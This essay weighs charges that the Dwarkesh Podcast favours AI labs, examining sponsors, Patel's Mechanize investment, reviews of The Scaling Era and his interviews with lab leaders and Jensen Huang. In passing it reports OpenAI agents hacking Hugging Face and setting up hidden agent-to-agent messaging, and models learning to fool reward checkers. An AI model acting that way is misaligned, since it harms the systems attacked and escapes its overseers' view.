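# Criticisms of the Dwarkesh Podcast as friendly to AI labs and AGI-boosting

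## The podcast and its ties to the AI industry

The *Dwarkesh Podcast* is a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, moved from India to the United States at eight and started the show in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He first called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham, and used it to talk to writers and technologists. He had not planned on podcasting, and recalled in *AMA*, a 2025 question-and-answer episode, that he was doing the show to find out what he wanted to do.

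Since then his guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk, the former British prime minister Tony Blair, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, described the show as "vital listening for those working on the technology". The Economist wrote in April 2025 that Patel had become "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". A year earlier, Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that the show was to the "doomer crowd", people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, what Joe Rogan's is to "jujitsu bros". Marantz's description is compatible with the others, because people who build AI and people who dread it mostly agree that its effects will be enormous.

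The podcast also covers subjects other than AI. Patel said in the question-and-answer episode that his most popular guest by far is the historian Sarah Paine, followed by David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA. He said Nadella and Zuckerberg come next, with the heads of the specialist AI companies lower down. In early March 2026, two of the five latest episodes on Patel's site were about history. The other three were with Amodei, Musk, and a researcher who thinks AI is missing something basic about the brain.

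AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, that train the most capable AI models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a human can. Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a short one puts it within a few years. Timelines matter commercially because investors will pay much more for a lab that is three years from AGI than for one that is thirty years away. So critics who say a show exaggerates how near AGI is may also be saying that it benefits the labs.

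### Four charges

TIME's entry also reported that some people had criticised podcasts like Patel's for being too friendly to tech leaders and letting them ramble, with less of the combativeness of the mainstream press. The entry's link for this leads to a March 2024 Bloomberg newsletter about a different host, Lex Fridman, so TIME was extending a complaint about the genre to Patel.

Pulled apart, the criticism contains four charges:

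- soft questions: Patel lets the leaders of AI labs talk and does not press them;
- a narrow choice of guests: he draws too heavily on people who work at the labs or share their outlook;
- an AGI framing: his questions assume that AGI is coming soon and ask only about the details;
- industry ties: he has money, friends and advertisers in the business he covers.

Any of these could be true without the others. A host can question a chief executive hard about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2030, yet stay within an AGI framing by never asking whether the method will get there at all. The framing also need not match the host's own view, and Patel's has changed. In June 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI was not imminent. By November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts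 in every field, by 2030.

The ties are the easiest of the four to check, because most of them are in writing.

### Sponsors

Patel sells advertising on the show. In the question-and-answer episode, he said that podcasting began to look like a living when he was shopping around ad spots for his April 2024 interview with Zuckerberg and realised he could afford a full-time editor. He also said in that episode that big guests do little to help a podcast grow. A famous guest may still make an episode easy to sell to advertisers, even while adding few lasting listeners. Access to the heads of large AI developers has therefore been worth money to him.

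AI labs have bought some of the podcast's advertising. An April 2025 episode included ads for Google's Gemini, which Dwarkesh Patel called "the model we use the most", and for Scale, which sells training data to the labs. xAI sponsored at least three episodes: *Dylan Patel* (2026) on 25 August, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 11 September and *Noam Brown* (2026) on 17 September. The xAI ads were for Grok Bot, an agent that carries out office tasks on its own cloud computer.

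Patel endorses the lab's product by describing his own use of it. In August he said it had searched his emails and direct messages to draw up a shortlist of video editors. Two weeks later he said it was picking out clips from rough cuts, and the week after that it was animating websites for the show's advertisements. This is a much closer tie than a banner ad on a news site, because Patel also asks the questions about the industry.

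However, xAI's advertising gave Dwarkesh Patel no obvious reason to go easy on the guests in these three episodes. Dylan Patel (no relation) runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and talked about how Anthropic and OpenAI would come to control most of the world's computing power. The September panelists came from three smaller companies. Noam Brown works at OpenAI, one of xAI's direct competitors. An interview with Musk while xAI was paying for advertisements would be more awkward. As of that spring's listings, his most recent appearance was in February 2026, half a year before these episodes.

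Other episodes had no lab among their sponsors. The advertisers on *Robert Caro* (2026), an October interview with the biographer, were Antithesis, which tests software; WorkOS, which sells login and permission features to software companies; and the trading firm Jane Street. The same three sponsored a debate on AI policy on 27 November. WorkOS, however, advertises OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, and Antithesis pitches itself as a check on code that AI agents write. Advertisers like these gain if AI spreads, whichever lab wins. If that influences the show, it probably encourages the AGI framing and puts hardly anyone in particular at a disadvantage.

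### The investment in Mechanize

Patel's most direct financial tie to the AI industry is his investment in Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders' launch statement of 17 April 2025, listed him as an investor, alongside Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher. The stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". In practice, the company builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks and learn from their scores. AI labs use these simulations to train their models; Mechanize does not train models itself. Patel therefore invested in a supplier to the companies whose leaders he interviews, and Mechanize still listed him as a backer in 2026.

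Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the founders of Mechanize, were the guests on the April 2025 episode that carried the Gemini advertisement. Patel disclosed his stake in the written notes, where he put "disclosure - I'm an angel investor" beside the company's name. His spoken introduction named Mechanize but didn't mention the stake, so listeners who hadn't read the notes would have started the interview without knowing about it.

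Patel then challenged Erdil in a way that doesn't sound as if he was protecting an investment. Erdil said that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might come around 2045. Patel asked why it should take so long, given the progress of the previous two years, and pressed him for some twenty minutes. He argued that current models were "almost there" and cited measurements by the evaluation group METR, by which the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. When Erdil answered that a model could know how to get through a Pokémon game and still be stuck in one cave for 48 hours, Patel replied that it only had to connect the knowledge to its actions. Erdil responded, "Yeah, but is that easy?" The exchange is evidence against the charge that Patel asks soft questions, but it supports the criticism of his AGI framing, since they were arguing about the date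 and neither doubted that machines would eventually take over all remote work.

Patel's stake may since have become valuable. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion. Earlier that year, Mechanize said it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. The talks with Google were unfinished, and an early investor's return would depend on terms that nobody had published. The size of Patel's stake is not public either.

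Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, returned on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within a few years. One of their subjects was whether to pause AI development, and Erdil thought it was too early to do so. This time neither the show notes nor Patel's introduction mentioned the investment. One line in the notes would have been enough, and it was still warranted even though Erdil no longer appeared as a founder of Mechanize. A pause would hurt a business that sells training material to AI labs, and the sums involved had grown a great deal since the first disclosure.

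### Friends and a publisher

Patel talks on air about his friendships with lab researchers. He recorded the question-and-answer episode with Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both of Anthropic, introduced them as friends, and mentioned a group chat and frequent meetings in person. He told them that "all the output from the podcast" comes from the two of them and a few others feeding him ideas, which he then uses in conversations. He was surely being too modest, since he said in the same episode that he spends one to two weeks on a guest's writings and past interviews before recording. But even if he exaggerated, his remark means that employees of one lab help supply the ideas behind his interviews, presumably including those with their own chief executive and his rivals. Douglas, who invested in Mechanize, had also been a guest before.

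Patel was still drawing on friends in September 2026, when his panel consisted of "three of my AI researcher friends": Beren Millidge of Zyphra, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines. Patel said he chose them because they worked at fairly open companies and could speak on the record. A reporter who kept a proper distance from the field might well have got less out of the discussion.

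In the Mechanize interview, Patel referred to "our friend Leopold", meaning Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and podcast guest who now runs a hedge fund. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Amodei. That connection is Aschenbrenner's and no fault of Patel's, but it suggests how closely the podcast's guests are linked.

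Patel and Gavin Leech assembled *The Scaling Era* (2025) mostly from the podcast's interviews, and the book has drawn criticism of its own. Stripe Press's page for the book lists Amodei, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, first among the interviewees. Stripe Press belongs to Stripe, a payments company. Collison, who runs Stripe, has also been a guest on the podcast and is one of the other investors in Mechanize. The Stripe connection is a weak tie to the AI labs but a very close one to San Francisco's technology business.

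In 2025 Patel described how he chooses guests, which is the nearest thing the podcast has to an editorial policy. He asks whether he wants to spend one or two weeks on the person's work, and he said he usually turns down influential people who ask to come on. In January 2026 he advertised for scouts, at $100 an hour, to find him guests in fields such as biology, history and economics. His stated criteria are based on interest and do not cover cases where a prospective guest's employer is also a sponsor or where Patel owns part of the guest's company.

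The podcast's ties to the industry have not kept the labs' critics off the show. *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) is an interview with one of the outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), the guest argues that the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Patel was right to disclose in the episode notes that Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but the appointment also shows that the range of critics is limited, since even a guest who wants the labs to pause this work may sit on a lab's board.

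### Motive and evidence

Money and friendship can give a host a motive to go easy on guests, but showing that Patel did so requires comparing his interviews. For example, one could check whether he treats a company that pays him more gently than its competitors, or whether he drops a line of questioning with a friend that he pursues with a stranger. In the one interview where he had a declared financial stake in the guests' company, he argued with them from the first minutes. A single case proves little, but this one is evidence against the simple claim that financial ties make him gentle.

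The criticism that Patel shares the AI industry's assumptions is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require him to have a motive. He has described himself as adjacent to the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, where people were discussing superintelligence long before there was much of an AI industry. He tries out ideas on lab researchers and spends his free time with them. Someone in that position would probably ask sharp, well-informed questions but leave certain others out, even without pressure from sponsors. His opening question to the September panel fits this pattern. He asked what the most likely technical reason would be if, in 2036, there were not billions of superintelligences transforming the world. The question did invite the panelists to make the sceptic's case, and Millidge and Schulman both took it up. But by framing it this way, Patel treated superintelligence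 within ten years as the default, so that only its absence needed explaining.

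## What reviewers and commentators have objected to

Most of the published criticism of Patel's work is about *The Scaling Era*, the book he made with Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research. They cut up the transcripts of Patel's interviews and sorted the pieces by subject into eight chapters, which run from scaling and safety to timelines. The book has about twenty contributors. Each chapter opens with Patel and Leech's own explanation and then moves between about a dozen fragments, so Amodei may be speaking on one page and Sutskever on the next.

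The book is a good guide to whom Patel was interviewing about AI, but it is less useful for judging how hard he presses people, because an excerpt can end before the follow-up question. Its material stops in November 2024, according to Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*. The authors also make claims of their own, which readers can check, and one about Google started an argument.

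### An oral history of the elite

The most substantial review is Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's *Between Hype and History*, published in American Affairs in February 2026. Brown-Heidenreich belongs to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. She begins by pointing out that oral historians have usually recorded people without much power, such as the steelworkers Studs Terkel interviewed. Patel recorded chief executives and their senior researchers, and she describes him as "open-minded, if not sympathetic, to their project". That phrase could mean that he stops short of sympathy or that he may well feel it, though the rest of her review fits the second reading better.

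She objects mainly to the book's narrow range of opinion. It has nothing from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) are a dead end. It also leaves out Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that scaling will run into fundamental limits. The main dissenter is François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, a well-known test of machine intelligence. "This is a community talking to itself," she wrote. The endorsements for the Stripe Press edition lend her some support, since one is from Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist.

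Brown-Heidenreich does not think Patel's later guests have changed this much. After the book came out, he interviewed Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, two researchers who are more cautious about scaling. In her view they are sceptics only by local standards, because they dispute whether AI will set off a singularity within years or merely become a trillion-dollar industry.

She also admires Patel and says she came to rely on his conversations for how to think about AI. She defends his closeness to the people he interviews, arguing that outsiders have described the labs badly and that understanding them requires someone to be in the room with the engineers. Patel rarely raises hot-button issues, even with founders who are in the news, and she thinks this is why they trust him enough to think out loud. This is a good answer to people who say he should behave more like a newspaper reporter,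 but it also supports part of their complaint, because by her account he wins that trust partly by avoiding certain topics.

Two of her other arguments are weaker. She says that Patel is free of financial conflicts because no AI lab has ever employed him, but by then Mechanize had been publicly naming him as an investor for ten months. She also says that if the book were merely hype, one would expect its contributors to agree more. Some of them expect AGI within five years and others within decades, and they disagree about whether present safety methods are adequate. Their disagreement is evidence against a co-ordinated sales pitch, but it is weaker evidence against the charge of an AGI framing, because people who share that framing can still disagree about dates.

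The book's last chapter, for example, collects the contributors' forecasts for AGI, which range from 2025 to 2040, though some people declined to answer. Brown-Heidenreich found this "apples-to-apples comparison" satisfying. But Arena's reviewer noticed a footnote to the chapter's title warning that each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI. Two people who both say 2030 may therefore be forecasting different things, so the list of dates can suggest more agreement than there is.

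### Leech's replies to two reviews

Matthew Hutson reviewed *The Scaling Era* and a book by Christopher Summerfield for The Wall Street Journal in September 2025. He objected that both books describe brains in bits and operations per second, measures that "don't apply and create a false hope of comparison". His objection is relevant to the AGI framing because one common argument for short timelines is based on estimates of how much computing a brain does and when machines will match it. Leech answered several reviewers, including Hutson, that November in his own Goodreads entry for the book. He replied sarcastically to Hutson that he was learning for the first time that computational neuroscience was a fake field.

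Leech is right that scientists measure signals in the brain in bits, so the units are legitimate. But estimates of the brain's total computing power differ by factors of thousands, which makes them of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, so a milder version of Hutson's objection still holds.

A reviewer in the AI Policy Bulletin complained that the book "doesn't define terms or pause for context". Leech answered that it has 140 definitions, and that the reviewer had called the glossary one of its most valuable parts. Brown-Heidenreich also found that the book defines its terms as they come up. Leech seems to be right, though this dispute has little bearing on whether the book is friendly to AI labs.

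### The missing sceptics

About three quarters of the book's roughly 300 Goodreads ratings were four or five stars, but Sebastian Gebski placed it between two and three stars in October 2025. He wrote that nearly all the interviewees were "strongly vested into LLM hype", that he missed a sceptical voice, and that much of what they said was subtle marketing.

If Gebski meant that the contributors have a commercial stake, he overstated his case. Many do, including Zuckerberg, Nadella, Hassabis, and Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. But the book also draws on the economist Tyler Cowen, the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, who were associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It would also be odd to call Eliezer Yudkowsky a marketer for the labs, since he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has spent much of his career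 warning that superintelligence would kill everyone.

Gebski was nearly right about scepticism. Most of the contributors from outside the labs are there because they think AI will be extremely powerful, and several of them are frightened of it. Chollet is the only prominent contributor who doubts that current kinds of models are intelligent in the relevant sense, and he worked at Google when Patel interviewed him. Looking only at the guests' employers would miss the problem, because Patel could replace every lab employee in the book with a worried outsider and still have hardly anyone who thinks the technology is overrated.

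Gebski also asked why Karpathy was missing. The book's material ends before Patel interviewed him. The appendix reprints *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay arguing that raw computing power has always beaten attempts to build human knowledge into machines. The book therefore presents Sutton as an authority for scaling, without the doubts about how far it goes that he later expressed on Patel's podcast.

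Some readers came away more convinced that AGI was close. Blazej Banaszewski wrote in June 2025 that the book's excitement was "highly contagious", and he took from it that anyone who dismissed the coming transformation must be resistant, ignorant or deluded. Another reader, who works in technology and had been sceptical of LLMs, said that the record of scaling had changed their mind quite a bit. But a third concluded in December 2025 that the people building AI had very little idea what they were doing, and credited Patel with asking the questions that exposed this. These reviews are too few to show which reaction is more common, but they show that the interviews can work as promotion for some readers and as an exposé for others.

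### Half of Google's code

In a May 2025 Goodreads review, Mindaugas Mozūras accused the book of a bias towards hyping AI and of misrepresenting evidence to that end. His example was the sentence "At Google, LLMs now complete 50 percent of code characters." He pointed out that Google's text gave that figure next to an "acceptance rate" of 37%. Leech took him to mean that engineers had kept only 37% of the AI's half, which would make the true share about 18% (0.50 × 0.37). Mozūras didn't do this calculation himself, but it follows naturally from his complaint. Leech agreed that Google's sentence was unclear but said that Google's graph supported the book.

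The figure comes from Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, and they define it as:

AI's share = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

AI's share of the code counts only suggestions that engineers accepted. The acceptance rate is a separate measure, the share of suggestions accepted out of those shown for more than 750 milliseconds. Suppose the tool offers 100 suggestions of 20 characters each and engineers accept 37, which adds 740 characters to the code. If the engineers type another 740 by hand, AI's share is 50%. Leech is right that multiplying this by 0.37 would subtract the 63 rejected suggestions from a figure that already excludes them.

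However, the formula also leaves out pasted text, and programmers paste a great deal. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, a later paper by Google engineers (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reported that AI's share in March 2025 was 70.6% excluding pasted text and 28.7% including it (apart from very long pastes and whole files). These figures imply that, of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

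Google gave no such breakdown for June 2024. If pasting was as common then, the book's 50% would have been about 20% of all characters going into the code. That is close to the 18% Leech rejected, but only by coincidence. It is also roughly close to Google's later figure of 25% for 2024, reported in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, although Google may have counted differently.

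Mozūras picked the wrong qualifier, but he was right that the sentence needed one. A reader who learns that LLMs "complete 50 percent of code characters" will probably imagine AI writing half of Google's software. Chandra and Tabachnyk measured an autocomplete tool, which finishes what an engineer has begun to type, and they compared it only with typing. The shorthand didn't originate in the book, since Chandra and Tabachnyk used almost the same words in their main text and put the definition in a footnote and a caption. Still, the book repeats a company's most flattering summary of its own product, which is a small instance of what the critics complain about.

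Mozūras also reasoned that if he had noticed a couple of such cases, there were probably more, but the one example he gave is weak support for that. Even if the sentence gave readers an inflated idea of 2024, it didn't mislead them about the trend. By 2026, Google put AI's share of its new code at 75%.

### Wonder and alarm

Kyle Paoletta criticised the podcast in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (December 2026), writing that Patel presents what AI can do "with a sense of wide-eyed wonder". The article is about technology shows made by and for insiders. It also discusses *All-In*, whose four hosts are venture capitalists; *The a16z Show*, which belongs to an investment firm with billions of dollars in AI start-ups; and *TBPN*, which OpenAI bought that spring for more than $100 million.

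Paoletta cites Patel's response to the Hugging Face hack as evidence, complaining that Patel was less interested in the law and the public's alarm than in the "technical minutiae". After OpenAI disclosed the hack in July 2026, politicians of both parties called for investigations and legal action. In a September poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Patel recorded a monologue on how the agents had worked, explaining that they had turned an internal system into a message board for talking to each other. He compared this to Philip II of Macedon building the army that his son Alexander would lead into Persia.

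This criticism fits what Brown-Heidenreich wrote about Patel's avoidance of hot-button issues, though she counted it in his favour. She also found that the book had little to offer policymakers. The comparison with the other shows is less fair. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the hosts of *All-In* speculated that he was part of a plot to bring in regulation. Two months later, Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who wants the labs to pause, at length. No lab or investment firm owns Patel's show. His fascination with how a group of AI agents organised a break-in needn't mean that he is relaxed about them, since someone frightened of AI agents would also have good reason to want the details.

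Paoletta heard wonder in the podcast, which Marantz had called a favourite of the "doomer crowd" in The New Yorker. A single forecast from the show can produce both reactions. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Christiano offers that as a reason to stop. An investor could take it as a reason to buy shares in an AI lab, and someone who thinks LLMs are overrated would probably call it hype whichever way he meant it. One Goodreads reviewer of *The Scaling Era* made roughly that complaint, objecting to "too much hyping up and talk about AI takeover scenarios".

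*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, gives a more specific account of how such talk can help the companies. It is about the industry at large, and it argues that discussion of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It argues that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

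This argument is a good one against people who claim both that AGI is near and that nobody can stop it, but Christiano claims only the first. By asking for a pause, he assumes that companies can choose to wait. His interview may well have added to the labs' reputation for building something momentous, but it also gave listeners a case for restraining them. Mowshowitz observed that the episode, more than usual, let a guest explain his view and deliver an urgent message. Critics of the genre object to letting guests talk at length when they run technology companies, but here the practice helped a guest who was asking the labs to stop.

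## How Patel questions lab leaders and sceptics

Patel publishes transcripts, so anyone can check whether he goes easy on the people who run AI labs. But a handful of chosen interviews cannot show how often he lets a weak answer go across the whole podcast. People remember the ones with Amodei, Musk or Nvidia's Jensen Huang because the guests are powerful or because an argument broke out afterwards. These interviews are better evidence of what he presses guests on and what he leaves alone.

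### Amodei's forecasts and Anthropic's spending

Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei is the best test of how he questions lab leaders. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any work a person does at a computer. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than its competitors. He argued that if work worth trillions of dollars is about to become available, a company should want the biggest data centre it can get.

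Amodei answered that a lab has to order computing power a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue stood at about $10 billion after growing tenfold a year, and at that rate would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if he bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was fairly sure when the technology would arrive, but much less sure how fast customers would start paying for it.

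Patel didn't accept this. He said he would happily spend $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses, because if banks and drug companies didn't want them, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei repeated that being wrong by one year would ruin the buyer. Patel replied that even the slow end of Amodei's own forecast, three years, implied wanting $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei said the industry was on course for multiple trillions a year by then. Patel pointed out that this figure covered the whole industry and tried to work out Anthropic's share. Amodei said the figures were too low but declined to give better ones.

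Anthropic had told investors it expected to be profitable from 2028, and Patel asked Amodei why the company would want to take profits just when the geniuses might arrive. He said he felt strange "convincing Dario to believe in AI progress". He concluded that the cautious spending made sense to him only if trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said that was not his view, and that he found it hard to imagine the industry not reaching trillions in revenue before 2030.

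These were hard questions. Patel accepted the forecast for the sake of argument to show that Amodei's spending didn't match it, and he got a testable prediction with a date. Fortune (2026) published a story about the bankruptcy answer the next day.

Patel was also sceptical that AI had made programmers more productive. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% slower. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, but his estimate of them was modest for someone in his position. He said coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months before.

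In the middle of that answer Amodei remarked that the pressure "to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible". Patel went straight back to productivity. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) devoted a whole article, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, to the conflict between safety and commercial pressure. Amodei had left OpenAI partly over safety, so his remark was an obvious opening to ask what Anthropic had given up.

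On regulation, Patel's objections were the opposite of those most critics of the labs raise. He described a bill before the Tennessee legislature that would make it an offence to train AI to give emotional support, and asked why Anthropic had opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei called the bill dumb, but said the moratorium would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years when Congress had no plan to do it instead. Patel returned to the subject twice, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers, and asking what Anthropic could do to protect those benefits.

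An industry lobbyist could have asked all of those questions. Amodei himself mentioned that some people thought his approach, which starts with transparency rules, was too slow for dangers he expected might be clear later that year. Patel never put that objection to him. He also didn't ask about copyright, Anthropic's safety policy, or unemployment in America, although Amodei is well known for warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs.

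Patel did ask who decides the principles in Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic trains its models to follow, given that Anthropic's staff write it and can change it at any time. Amodei answered partly that outsiders can compare different companies' constitutions and criticise them. Patel said real constitutions don't work like that. He then rather warmly compared the idea to libertarian plans for an archipelago of competing charter cities, and the conversation moved away from who holds Anthropic to account.

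### Musk, Zuckerberg and Brown

Patel and John Collison, Patrick's brother and Stripe's co-founder and president, interviewed Musk the same month. Ma (2026), another Fortune writer, led with Musk's claim that AI would be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade. His plan included a terawatt of AI chips by 2030, when the world had perhaps 25 gigawatts at the time of the interview. Patel asked how, and Musk said he would need some very big factories. Patel suggested that Musk was planning to do without the knowledge of 10,000 PhDs in Taiwan. Musk said most engineers don't have a PhD, asked whether his hosts had one, and admitted he didn't yet know how to build a chip factory but would figure it out. The conversation moved on, and Patel soon told Musk he found SpaceX's way of paying for each new rocket remarkable.

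Patel was much more persistent about Grok, xAI's model. Musk thinks an AI that wants to understand the universe must seek the truth and will therefore want humanity to flourish. Patel replied that Nazi and Soviet physicists had been very good at finding the truth about physics. Musk said humans were more interesting than rocks, and Patel asked why they would be more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. When Musk said most of what colonises the galaxy would be robots, Patel asked why the AI wouldn't prefer those. Patel called Musk "in some sense" a doomer after he conceded that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

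Patel then raised a technical objection. Labs train models by rewarding them when a checker says they have solved a problem, and models sometimes learn to fool the checker. He asked what would stop a much smarter model from lying about, say, an engine design that no human could verify. Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, and Patel said a model could get the physics right and still lie to people. Mowshowitz thought Musk was "more confused than ever about alignment", the problem of making AI want what people want it to want. He also noted, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that the recent news about Twitter, which Musk owns, never came up.

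When Patel interviewed Zuckerberg in April 2025, Meta's newest model, Llama 4, had done poorly against its competitors. Patel listed some of the results and asked about the impression that open models were falling further behind. Zuckerberg said the public rankings were skewed towards particular uses. Patel asked which measure he wanted to win on, and Zuckerberg chose the value people got from Meta's own assistant. Patel objected that nobody could compare that with other companies' models. They also discussed AI companions, and Zuckerberg made the much-quoted remark that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about fifteen.

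Patel was more admiring at the start of his September 2026 interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI. OpenAI had just announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and Patel said he was shocked by the scale. He had calculated that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to match it. But he also asked whether the agents lost much efficiency by working in parallel, and Brown admitted that there wasn't very good science on that yet. From the fortieth minute, they discussed the Hugging Face hack, the gap between OpenAI's internal and released models, and how anyone would know that alignment was solved. No chapter of the episode is about OpenAI's legal responsibility for the hack, which is what Paoletta had complained about.

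### Forty minutes with Jensen Huang

The interview that did most for Patel's reputation as a tough questioner was with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia rather than a lab. Many of the labs train their models on Nvidia's chips. In April 2026 the two talked for nearly an hour about Nvidia's business, including whether AI would soon write programs so easily that customers would no longer need Nvidia's software. Then Patel raised export controls, the American rules that limit which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and they argued about them for 37 minutes.

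Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview but was withholding it from the public because the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in operating systems and browsers. This gave American companies time to fix them. Patel argued that they had this chance because American labs had more computing power. With more Nvidia chips, he said, a Chinese lab might have built such a model first, and it could have run a million copies to hack systems instead of a thousand.

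Huang said China already had all the computing power it needed for that. It had cheap energy and a huge chip industry, so it could use more of its older chips, and Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. If Nvidia stayed out of China, he said, developers there would build their models for Huawei's chips and the rest of the world might follow. Patel answered that Tesla and Apple had sold plenty of cars and phones in China without locking anyone in. Huang called this a loser attitude and said, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." He later described the extremes in Patel's argument as childish. When Patel offered to change the subject, Huang told him he was enjoying it.

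Patel then found what looks like a weak point in Huang's argument. Huang was saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that China would do exactly the same things without them. Huang replied that people take the only choice they have when there isn't a better one. Patel pointed out that the sale does make a difference if the better chip lets a Chinese lab train a better model. "And of course we're going to send them compute," Huang said. "So what?" In his view, America would benefit from having the world build on its technology. When Patel asked him to leave the benefits aside and just acknowledge a potential downside, Huang described the downside of losing the Chinese market.

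Most published reactions were critical of Huang. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, found him unconvincing on both competition and China, but called the interview a Rorschach test because some people in the industry had seen Huang bravely defending Nvidia against a needlessly adversarial host. The investor Michael Burry wrote that "Dwarkesh nailed it" and that Huang "squirmed and obfuscated". Burry had been betting against Nvidia's shares since November 2025, as Malik (2026) noted in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘Squirmed And Obfuscated’*, so his praise should carry less weight. Mowshowitz, who owned Nvidia shares, still thought Patel had done a great job and Huang's arguments were weak. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, sympathised with Huang's wish to keep China dependent on American technology but found him far too dismissive.

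The comparison with other hosts also favours Patel. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Huang had done more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began in October 2022, and hardly any had really raised chips or China. One of those interviewers, a former deputy secretary of defense who runs a national security think tank, joked about his brain scan instead.

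The blogger Joel Place, in *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra*, thinks Patel pressed Huang for too long, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Patel spent nearly 40 minutes trying to make Huang say something that, in Place's view, he was never going to say. Place prefers Ezra Klein, who in his experience almost never raises the same objection twice and trusts the audience to notice a bad answer. He argues that a forced concession, unlike a guest's stories and knowledge, isn't something only that guest can give.

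Place is right that the conversation goes in circles, and the podcast would probably have been better ten minutes shorter. But Huang's "So what?" came late, after a lot of repetition. It makes his position much clearer than his earlier claim that China already had enough chips, because he was no longer saying that the sales would make no difference. An interviewer using Klein's method might not have got that answer.

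None of this is strong evidence of how Patel treats AI labs. Nvidia sells to the labs, and its interests conflict with Anthropic's over export controls, which Amodei supports and Huang wants removed. Patel's main example was an Anthropic model, and he relied on Anthropic's account of its dangers. He also quoted Amodei, who had compared chip sales with Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. Huang asked why Patel was "so fixated on that AI model? That one company?" This was the closest any of these people came to accusing Patel of speaking for Anthropic. Patel answered that such models made dangerous cyberattacks possible.

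The resemblance was strong enough that when Patel went on to compare computing power to enriched uranium, The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* attributed his analogy to Amodei.

### Playing devil's advocate

Before the argument began, Patel told Huang that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was a good idea. He said he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests and had therefore asked Amodei the opposite question.

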